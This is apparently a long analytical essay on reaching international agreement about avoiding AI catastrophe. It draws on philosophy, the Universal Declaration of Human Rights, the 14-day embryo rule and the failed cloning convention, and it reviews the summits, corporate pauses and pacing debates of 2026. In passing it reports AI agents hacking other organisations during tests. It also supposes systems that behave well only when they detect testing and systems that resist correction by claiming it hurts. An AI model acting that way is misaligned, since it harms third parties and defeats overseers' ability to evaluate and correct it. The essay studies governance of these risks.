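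Competition encourages the change, because a company that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that does not, and a government that insists on human judgement may fall behind its rivals. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, people with little economic power find it harder to influence laws, and AI systems that produce most of the culture can affect whether people object at all. The closest existing parallel is a state funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes.

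In one test case, AI systems run a country's companies, draft its laws and decide most of its court cases, and this has gone well so far. People are healthy and rich, and they can still vote to remove any system, although they rarely do. The government now proposes to let an AI system set the national budget.

The parties might all agree that humanity must not lose control permanently and still disagree about this vote, because no single step is permanent. Suppose the country has already handed over twenty such tasks and has a 95% chance of being able to take back any one of them. If it needs all twenty to govern itself, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of being able to take them all back. Someone who judged each proposal separately could have had good reason to approve every one.

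As long as people are comfortable, those who hold the person-affecting or total view may see little to object to, and a contractualist can accept the arrangement if later generations could undo it. A republican would want to stop well before the point of no return, since people who can recover power only in theory already depend on somebody else's goodwill. Kantians could disagree among themselves, because a free person exercises her agency when she delegates a task but may not make herself a ward for life. Many Christians and Muslims would have objected earlier, when machines took over the courts or most people's work. A Buddhist might object mainly if the comfort kept people from practising.

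This disagreement also affects the question of delay. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch gives people very long, healthy lives, but the model doesn't specify who governs them. The same future could therefore count as a success in his model and as the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who supports the shared aim because she wants to live for centuries may be working toward a future that a republican ally joined the agreement to prevent.

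### Safeguards that might wrong AI systems

Developers confine AI systems, monitor them constantly, deceive them in tests, alter their values and delete them, all of which would be seriously wrong to do to people. In "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argue that safety and welfare conflict to some extent if some AI systems could have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Bostrom's timing paper sets aside digital minds with moral status as too exotic for its purposes. Someone drafting an agreement on avoiding AI catastrophe can't set them aside, because some of the parties who share that aim already disagree about them.

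Suppose developers want to put 100 million copies of a system through distressing tests and then delete them. They think there is a 1% chance that the copies are conscious, so the expected number of victims is one million. If the tests cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they save an expected eight million or so people alive today. Someone who gives each copy the same weight as a person would allow the tests. With a billion copies, the expected number of victims would be ten million, and she would forbid the tests if the only people she counted as saved were those already alive. These figures are very uncertain, since nobody knows how to estimate the chance that the copies are conscious, or whether deleting one copy among millions resembles a death.

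Someone who takes this possibility seriously also has to reconsider the delay formula. If AI systems can be among "the living", a census of humans no longer gives N, and a developer could increase N by making more copies of a system.

Other parties would reason differently. A Catholic who follows the Vatican's 2025 note would say that the system only performs functions, so testing it wrongs nobody. A Buddhist who thinks it might suffer could see the tests as a breach of the first precept. A Kantian who considered it a rational agent could not allow the tests, though she might restrain it in self-defence, as she could a dangerous human being. Sutton would object to keeping it as a slave, however dangerous it was.

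The evidence is also open to manipulation. A system that had learned to resist correction would have a motive to claim that correction hurt, while developers save money by assuming that it does not. Treating such claims as proof would weaken the safeguards, but ignoring them altogether could permit cruelty on an enormous scale.

Some precautions avoid most of the conflict. A developer can store a system instead of deleting it, so that switching it off need not be final. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Developers could also run distressing tests on fewer copies of a system. Because these steps give up almost no safety, all the parties could accept them.

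### Where the answers match, and what can wait

The table shows the choice that follows most naturally from each reason. The choices for the delay assume that it would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 points and that the AI would prevent nearly all deaths.

| Reason | Delay AI by a year | Monitor private computers | Hand over government by degrees | Run distressing tests on AI that may be conscious |
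|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes, unless other dangers grow faster | Only if the future is better on balance | Yes, if it makes the future better | Weigh AI welfare against the human future |
| Person-affecting view | No | Only if the living are better off on balance | Yes, while people are comfortable | Depends on whether AI systems count as people |
| Contractualism | Divided | Only if necessary and limited | Only while people can reverse it | Depends on whether AI systems can have complaints |
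| Kantian respect | Yes, without people's consent to the risk | Doubtful | Not if it becomes permanent | No, if AI is a rational agent |
| Republicanism | Yes, if the public controls the decision | No, without accountability | No, well before it becomes permanent | Unclear |
| Christian and Muslim stewardship | Mostly yes | Divided | No, and often from an early stage | Yes for Catholics who follow the Vatican, otherwise unsettled |
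| Buddhist precepts | Unclear | Unclear | Few objections if people can still practise | No, if AI can suffer |
| **Where they agree** | Wait when the risk is high and falling quickly | Inspect large data centres | Keep the ability to take power back, for most parties | Store systems, and avoid needless distress |

The parties can leave some of these disagreements unresolved for now. They don't have to decide whether to monitor private computers while dangerous training still requires large data centres, provided the inspectors' powers don't grow unnoticed. They can also postpone deciding whether AI systems are conscious, so long as developers store the systems and keep distressing tests to a minimum. But tests can't be undone, so the number of copies needs a limit before anyone knows whether the systems are conscious.

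The parties cannot postpone deciding whether to delay a system's launch. If they haven't agreed by the time the system is ready, its developer will decide for them and probably launch it. The decision about gradually transferring power to AI is even harder to postpone, because it has no such deadline. Companies and governments are already deciding which tasks to hand over, and parties who wait for an obvious moment to object may find they needed to object several years earlier.

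## Providing in advance for disagreement

The parties to an agreement can't foresee every case that will divide them, but they can decide in advance how to handle such cases. They can draw on three earlier attempts to agree without shared reasons. Governments still quote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights nearly eighty years after adopting it. Scientists have kept to a 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research since the 1980s. But negotiations for a United Nations convention against human cloning failed, although no government in the talks defended cloning babies.

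### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, sent a questionnaire about human rights to philosophers, scientists and public figures. Gandhi answered that his illiterate but wise mother had taught him that rights come from doing one's duty. Other replies drew on Marxist, Confucian, Hindu and Muslim ideas. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who introduced the published replies, described a meeting at which someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

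A party to an incompletely theorized agreement can remain certain of its own reasons, so long as it can leave them out of the text. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) quotes Maritain as "quite certain" that his own justification of human rights was the only one with a firm foundation in truth. Maritain added that he could still agree in practice with people who were just as certain of theirs.

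The UN commission that wrote the declaration made little use of UNESCO's results, and its own members did more to keep disputed reasons out of the text. When Brazil proposed saying that God had created people in his image, P. C. Chang of China pointed out that his country contained a large part of humanity and had ideals of its own, which he had refrained from proposing. He hoped other delegates would show the same consideration. The final text describes people as "endowed with reason and conscience" without specifying who endowed them.

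On 10 December 1948, 48 countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none voted against it and eight abstained. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, complaining, among other things, that it did too little to condemn fascism. South Africa, which was building apartheid, also abstained, as did Saudi Arabia, which objected to the freedom to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister defended that freedom by quoting the Qur'an.

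Vague wording postponed other arguments. The declaration gives everyone a right to life but does not mention abortion or the death penalty, so governments that execute prisoners and governments that refuse to can both quote it. When the UN turned the declaration into binding treaties, governments disagreed so much about economic rights that they wrote two covenants. The United States has never ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. In 1993 Asian governments meeting in Bangkok accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to bear in mind national and regional differences.

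The declaration's long survival is weak evidence that its parties agree, because no court could enforce it and so no government had to renounce it to escape a ruling. Critics could still quote it. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies, which had abstained in the vote on the declaration, promised to act in conformity with it, and dissidents in Moscow began to document violations.

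Taylor hoped for a worldwide overlapping consensus on norms of conduct, and he doubted that the parties needed a shared word for the underlying value. The Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma had objected that "dignity" belongs to the same Western philosophy as rights, but Taylor thought Onuma's alternative, well-being, might be too vague. An agreement on AI could likewise do without a shared word for what makes humanity valuable.

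Even the choice to word a norm as a right or as a prohibition can bring in a theory. Taylor notes that a person can in principle waive a right, but she cannot set aside a rule against killing her. If an agreement on AI gave people a right to govern themselves, a contented population might claim to waive it and hand power to a machine forever. A prohibition on permanent disempowerment would rule out that claim. Drafters who prefer the language of rights could instead call the right inalienable, as John Locke did with certain rights to address the same difficulty.

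Maritain's ideologues agreed on condition that nobody asked why, but Taylor thought people should ask eventually. He regarded agreement on norms as a first stage that would stay fragile until the parties understood one another's reasons. People who find each other's reasons bizarre or contemptible are unlikely to trust each other to interpret a norm. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), which summarises the workshop where Taylor presented the paper, records an objection from Donald Emmerson, a participant. Emmerson pointed out that Taylor's idea came from liberal democracies, and that an authoritarian state leaves people little room to reach a consensus. Such a state can still sign an agreement on AI, but the other parties may never learn what its citizens think.

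### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, British scientists could experiment on human embryos without any law governing the work. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend legislation. Some people thought an embryo was already a human being and that nobody should experiment on it. Others thought it was "simply a collection of cells", a phrase that The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* quotes from the committee's report.

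The committee declined to say when human life begins. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, it held that any answer would mix facts with moral judgements, and asked the practical question of how far into an embryo's development scientists could justifiably destroy it. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* calls this approach relativist. That seems too strong, because people can, as Maritain did, leave a question open without denying that it has a right answer.

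Franklin's *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019) dates the key decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The members based their limit on the primitive streak, a structure that forms in the embryo about two weeks after fertilization. Warnock wanted the law to specify a number of days, which inspectors could monitor more easily than a stage of development. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) repeats her remark that "Everyone can count up to 14".

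No theory of the embryo's moral status required a limit of 14 days. Someone who believes that a person exists from conception would choose zero, and someone who cares only about suffering could accept a much later limit. People have since justified the limit in different ways. *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* explains that the embryo can no longer become twins after that point, so it is a definite individual. A prize essay, *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet*, claims instead that the committee took the start of neural development, at about 17 days, and subtracted a few days to be safe. *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, published by the British fertility charity PET, says that many supporters of the limit mistake the primitive streak for a nervous system.

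People's different reasons for accepting the 14-day limit only matter once someone proposes 28 days, because the reasons then support different answers. Someone who accepted 14 days because the embryo becomes an individual around then has no reason to stop at 28 in particular, whereas someone worried about pain might accept 28 days if convinced that the embryo still couldn't feel any.

The committee was never unanimous. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The report included their dissents. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, lists the majority's main recommendations, including the 14-day limit, a licence for every project and a new statutory authority. Parliament enacted them in 1990. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that the law made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for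 more than 14 days.

For decades the limit barely restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. The first real test came in 2016. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, two teams, one American and one British, grew embryos almost to the limit and then stopped. The British team was legally required to stop, but the American team was following an international norm. That is good evidence that people will respect a limit they didn't set, although neither team gave up much by stopping.

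Pressure to extend the 14-day limit has grown since then. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), points out that scientists can increasingly sustain embryos beyond 14 days. In 2024 it recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Health Council of the Netherlands had already recommended 28 days, according to *Human embryo research* by the law firm Bristows. Warnock told The Observer that researchers should first make full use of the days they had, because opponents of all embryo research would seize on any attempt to extend the limit.

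The Dutch have so far kept the 14-day limit. In November 2026 their Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research and study them for up to 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Those four members of Warnock's committee had opposed creating embryos, and more than forty years later the issue still divided legislators almost evenly.

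### How the cloning convention failed

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN to draft a convention against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Agreement looked easy because governments everywhere condemned the idea. It also began to look urgent in December 2002, when a company linked to a religious group claimed, without evidence, to have produced the first cloned baby.

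But scientists also wanted to clone human embryos for their stem cells, destroying the embryos within days. Some governments opposed reproductive cloning because it might injure the child or burden her with being someone's copy. This research cloning produces no child, so they saw little wrong with it. Others opposed reproductive cloning because they believed that an embryo is a human life. They considered research cloning even worse, since it creates a life in order to destroy it. The two groups had opposed cloning babies for different reasons, and those reasons led them to disagree about cloning embryos.

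Costa Rica and the United States led a group that wanted to ban both kinds of cloning. Belgium led another that wanted to ban reproductive cloning immediately and let each country decide about research cloning. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter. A year later the delegates gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

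The declaration calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Readers can take "inasmuch as" to mean either "because" or "to the extent that". Britain voted against the text because it feared that "human life" implied a total ban, and it continued to allow research cloning.

The delegates agreed on banning cloned babies and could have signed a treaty that did only that. Supporters of a total ban refused because they thought a narrow treaty would imply that research cloning was acceptable. It would also have required scientists to destroy every cloned embryo, since nobody could let one develop into a baby. Supporters also saw that the popular ban on cloned babies might help a ban on research cloning pass, and that they would probably never get the research ban if they accepted the narrow treaty.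 For the same reasons, someone who thinks it wrong to build superintelligence at all may refuse to sign rules on testing it.

The Council of Europe had avoided this problem with its 1998 protocol, which prohibits creating a "human being" genetically identical to another but lets each country define the term. The Netherlands declared that it took the term to mean only people who had been born. What the protocol forbids therefore varies by country.

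The failure at the UN is awkward for Taylor. Delegates had spent three years explaining their reasons, and understanding the other side seems to have confirmed their opposition. Warnock's committee faced much the same dispute about embryos, but Parliament could outvote the minority and bind it by law. A government that lost a vote at the UN could stay out of the treaty.

### A clear line or a flexible standard

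A drafter could write one of the rules proposed earlier so that it provides for disputes of this kind. The rule would forbid any developer to train or release a highly capable system until an independent body has found that people can control it.

"Highly capable" is a flexible standard that can cover systems nobody has imagined yet, but a developer and an inspector could disagree in good faith about whether a system meets it. A clear rule avoids that dispute. Sunstein valued rules partly because people can apply them without agreeing on their purpose, so supporters of the 14-day limit can obey it even if they are wrong about the biology. He also warned that rules go out of date and fit some cases badly. For example, a speed limit of 60 forbids a driver from going faster to get a dying patient to hospital but allows driving at 55 in thick fog.

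The British law combines the two. As the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an advisory body, explains, the Act forbids anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, and adds that the streak counts as having appeared by the end of 14 days. The AI clause could copy this:

*A developer needs approval once a system can perform any task on an agreed list of dangerous tasks, and in any case before using more than a fixed amount of computation to train it.*

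The list would cover a dangerous system that took little computation to train, and the number would still apply if the parties disagreed about the list. Some developments may still escape both. Scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilization, so their age cannot be counted in days since fertilization. Similarly, a developer might avoid a limit on training any single AI system by linking many small ones together.

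### What will count as evidence

Rawls thought that an agreement on principles was "worthless" unless the parties also agreed on how to conduct an enquiry and assess evidence. Without that, they cannot tell whether anyone has satisfied the principles. He proposed relying on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. This is less helpful for AI, because scientists disagree about whether people could control a system more capable than they are. The parties can still agree on a procedure:

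*Twelve experts will examine the system using tests that the developer has not seen. The developer may release it only if at least nine find that people can control it.*

If the experts split six to six, the developer has to wait. But if the clause required nine experts to find the system dangerous before anyone could stop it, the same split would permit the release. The burden of proof decides the cases where experts disagree, which will probably be the important ones, so parties who fear delay will fight hard over who bears it. It is better for them to do that before they sign than when a particular company is waiting for an answer.

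The procedure needs some room to change, because developers will prepare for any test a treaty names, and a system might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. The parties could keep the burden of proof fixed and let the experts revise the tests. They would still have to agree on who chooses the experts, since a government that expects to lose the vote will question how the experts were chosen.

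Rules of evidence also settle only disputes about facts. No experiment could have told the UN's delegates how much a cloned embryo was worth.

### A body that decides by analogy

Sunstein thought that lawyers manage without much theory because they reason by analogy. Suppose a court has ruled that an employer may not fire a worker for serving on a jury. Another employer then fires a worker for refusing to lie under oath. A judge can decide that the cases are alike because both employers punished someone for doing a legal duty. She needs that modest principle to know which similarities matter, but she doesn't need a theory of employment.

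The independent body in the AI clause could work the same way. Suppose it has ruled that a developer needs new approval after letting a system rewrite its own training code, because nobody could check the changes in time. Suppose another developer then lets a system choose its own training data. The body's members would ask whether anyone could check those choices, and a contractualist and a Muslim jurist might well agree on the answer.

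This method can deal with cases that the drafters never foresaw, but it works less well when there are few settled cases to start from. A new body would have none of the centuries of cases that judges rely on. The parties could provide some by deciding twenty invented cases before signing, and if they couldn't agree on any, they would learn that they don't have an agreement.

A more serious danger is drift. Each decision can closely resemble the previous one, until the body approves something that all its members would have rejected at the start, much as a country might give up control by handing over one task at a time. A short addition to the clause could help:

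*The body must compare each new system with the original agreed cases as well as with its latest decisions.*

The members would also have great power to decide what the agreement means, so a government might insist on choosing its own member and expect that member to follow its orders.

### Reservations on the record

Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who objects to superintelligence in itself, could support the clause with a reservation:

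*We support this clause, but we would oppose the release of superintelligence even if people could control it.*

Allies such as Bengio, who hope for safe superintelligence, would then know when they might lose his support. The dissents in Warnock's report gave a similar warning about creating embryos. Reservations can also let a party join an agreement it would otherwise refuse, as the Dutch declaration on cloning may have done.

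Reservations can also empty an agreement of content. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not make a reservation that is incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. A reservation exempting every military system from the AI clause would surely fail that test, but other parties may tolerate it to keep a powerful state from leaving. Several governments joined the 1979 UN convention on discrimination against women with reservations that they would follow it only where it did not conflict with Islamic law. Other governments protested, but most of these reservations stayed in place for years.

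Maritain's silence also has some merit. Putting a position in a treaty may make a leader feel obliged to defend it, when they could otherwise have quietly abandoned it.

### Review dates

The British embryo law has no regular date for review. PoliticsHome noted that Parliament had updated it only once in 35 years, while the science changed beyond recognition. In 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics arranged for more than 100 members of the public to discuss the 14-day limit, as part of a review it had started on its own initiative (*Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'*, 2026).

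France writes reviews into its bioethics law. The 1994 act required Parliament to re-examine it within five years, and the 2004 act that followed did the same. Parliament took ten years the first time and seven the second, but the reviews led to new laws. Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, considers what the next update might mean for embryo models made from stem cells, which were not an issue in 1994.

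A review date also makes it easier for doubters to sign, because they can accept a limit for a year that they would never accept permanently. The disadvantage is that every review gives opponents an appointment to attack the whole agreement, as Warnock feared. The clause should also provide for a deadlock:

*The parties will review the limit on computation every six months. It stays in force until they agree on another.*

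If the limit lapsed whenever a review failed, any party could end it by refusing to compromise. If it stayed in force, parties that like it would have a reason to obstruct the review. Keeping it in force seems safer when the mistake to avoid is an irreversible catastrophe, though a party that considers only the interests of people alive today may still want it to expire.

### Triggers fixed before anyone knows whom they will bind

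In 1984 no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for 14 days, so the limit took nothing away from anyone. The cloning talks began too late to agree on a limit before anyone stood to lose by it. Britain had already legalised research cloning in 2001, and governments knew which of their scientists a total ban would stop. Rawls made a more extreme version of this idea famous with a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their position in society.

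A trigger for the AI clause might read:

*When any developer's system first designs a more capable successor without human help, every developer must stop training larger systems until the independent body has reported.*

A company that signed this would risk having to stop after its own success, but it would be protected if a rival succeeded first. Similarly, the parties could settle the delay case before any particular patients are waiting for a particular cure, by agreeing how large a reduction in risk would justify waiting another year.

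Companies are only partly ignorant of who will reach the trigger first. The leading company has a fair idea that it will, and a company far behind would welcome almost any halt. Choosing a more distant trigger makes it harder to guess who will reach it first, but also harder to know whether it is the right trigger. The developer that reaches it will have a strong incentive to argue that a human helped and the trigger has not been met, so someone else should decide whether it has.

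### When the parties have to argue about theory

Sunstein thought that courts needed a good deal of theory to decide some cases at all, and to decide others well. When two modest principles conflict, or somebody denies that two cases are really alike, a judge must give a more general reason. Settled decisions may also be consistently unjust. Stability is usually desirable, but not in a system of racial segregation. He also saw no reason to forbid judges to use a good theory if they could persuade one another of it.

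The word "people" in the AI clause could force such an argument. Suppose someone claims that a digital copy of a dead engineer can control a system. The independent body could compare the copy to a living engineer or to a computer program, but it can't choose between these analogies without some view of what makes someone a person. Its earlier decisions could also turn out to have been wrong. If it had spent ten years treating AI systems as tools and then found strong evidence that they suffer, consistency with its past decisions would be a poor reason to keep treating them that way.

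Arguing about theory doesn't guarantee an answer, as the cloning talks showed. Judges who still disagree can vote, and a later court can overrule their decision. The parties to an AI agreement would need their own way to end the argument, and some decisions would leave no one able to correct them. They could agree that nobody may take an irreversible step until they settle a dispute about theory. People who want the medical benefits of AI soon would object that deaths during the delay are also irreversible.

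## Judging whether the AI agreements made so far are holding

Nobody can observe a party's reasons directly, so anyone judging an agreement has to look at conduct. An agreement is probably holding if the parties interpret it the same way, act on it when they have to give something up to do so, and keep to it after gaining an advantage over other parties. Any of these signs can mislead, as when a company delays a product that wasn't ready and presents the delay as a sacrifice.

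A party that fails to act on an agreement may still care about its goal. Suppose several skippers share a bay and agree that the cod must not die out, but one of them won't cut his catch. He may think there are plenty of cod, which is a disagreement about facts. He may care more about this year's income than about the cod, which is a disagreement about values. He may be willing to cut his catch if he could see that the others had cut theirs, in which case he lacks trust. Or he may plan to beat the others by catching more while they hold back. To find out which, the others could ask what he would do if a survey proved that the cod were nearly gone and every boat carried an inspector.

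### The summits after Bletchley

The governments that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 met again in Seoul the following May. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union promised to work out when an AI system's risks would count as severe, and mentioned systems that could evade human oversight. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

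In Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments, this time including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security. Very little of the statement concerned catastrophe, so neither refusal shows that a government had stopped caring about it.

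A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The head of the American delegation told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

The governments therefore reached agreement again by agreeing on less. Work on the Seoul thresholds would have shown whether they understood the Bletchley Declaration in the same way, but they turned to other subjects at the later summits. At these meetings, governments disagreed about whether international rules would help and whose companies the rules would hold back, but none argued that losing control of AI would be acceptable.

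### The United Nations and the G20

The danger returned to the agenda in September 2026. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

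It's encouraging that Altman and Delangue could appear together two months after one company's agents attacked the other's site. But a briefing doesn't commit anyone to anything, and both the United States and China can veto a Security Council resolution. At the start of the month, a US official also said the country would press the other G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

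On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a compact on AI for G20 leaders to agree in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) lists its four parts: people should be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks; and the public should benefit.

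Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

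He and Trump disagree about the facts, since Trump has called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Better evidence might reduce that disagreement, but it might not persuade the US to join the compact, because independent experts would still be examining mostly American companies, and the G20 works by consensus.

### Two names for one dialogue

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed to use the American term.

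The difference is less serious than it looks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and a few days later ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead. The term now means AI of any kind in White House documents, whereas in the October 2025 statement it meant AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. An American promise about superintelligence could therefore refer to ordinary chatbots or to AI that nobody has built, and drafters should ask which is meant.

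The two governments' accounts of later talks differ more in substance. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". China's state news agency reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. Both leave more room for dispute than the narrower 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers only military action, and somebody would have to decide what counts as "major". Xi's remark covers AI in general but is only a proposal.

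Before the meeting, Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences, which were obvious that week. Washington had just tightened its restrictions on the technology China needs for AI, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

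The dialogue survived the quarrel over chips, which is some evidence that the agreements are holding. But a channel for reporting accidents protects both governments and requires them to give up almost nothing, as when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles.

Competition is the main obstacle to a more demanding agreement, but the Chinese and American governments may also disagree about values. Both want humans to control AI, but they haven't settled which humans. A Chinese official may think first of control by the Communist Party, while an American official may think of voters or shareholders.

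### What the companies gave up

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for more dangerous systems. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is hard to reconcile with what the company promised in Seoul, although companies there could choose their own thresholds. Anthropic argued that a developer who stops alone leaves AI development to less careful rivals. It still thought catastrophe should be prevented, but no longer believed that stopping alone would do so.

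Many of the industry's employees see the problem the same way. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

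Their comments read like a small incompletely theorized agreement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The computer scientist Dawn Song was concerned about cyberattacks, and Laura Weidinger about a "mindless race" that might not serve the public. They may disagree once the tools exist, because better security could satisfy someone worried about cyberattacks but would not satisfy someone who objects to the race itself.

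The summer's incidents led to several pauses. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. These pauses show that companies will give something up, but they don't show that the companies did it to avoid extinction, because a firm whose software attacks other firms also has to think about lawsuits, customers and regulators.

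Anthropic's next delay is better evidence, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and for longer if he was not satisfied by January. The company had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, which made it an awkward time to slow down. But the shares rose more than 8% that day, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

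Amodei also wants a law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days. The gap gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

There is also evidence in the other direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding provides a baseline, but it doesn't show that Amodei ignored his own advice, because he called for a slower pace only during METR's review. If METR repeats the review next autumn and finds that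 the pace has doubled again, Anthropic will have to explain what its waiting periods achieved. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the company had removed a lot from the published report and that this made METR's work harder to check.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace, and the replies

Amodei published his first essay on the subject, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls.

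Altman agreed that the industry had to slow down and pledged to give evaluators the same access. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Zuckerberg and Amodei have both held back a model, so they agree that a developer should sometimes wait. They seem to disagree about whether each company's own caution is enough. That is a question of fact, but a chief executive who is trying to catch up also has a commercial reason to say it is enough. Trump disputes the danger and wants to preserve the American lead. Even if he accepted the danger, he might refuse a limit that he thought China would evade.

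Amodei's position is the hardest to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason is about competition and trust, the second is partly about values, and the third is about facts. If every country joined a pause and could verify that the others had stopped, only the last two would remain.

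In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause in that case, and presumes that he would not. If Amodei would accept a pause that everyone joined, inspections could bring him closer to the campaigners who want to ban superintelligence. Otherwise, the two sides would still disagree even with inspectors in place.

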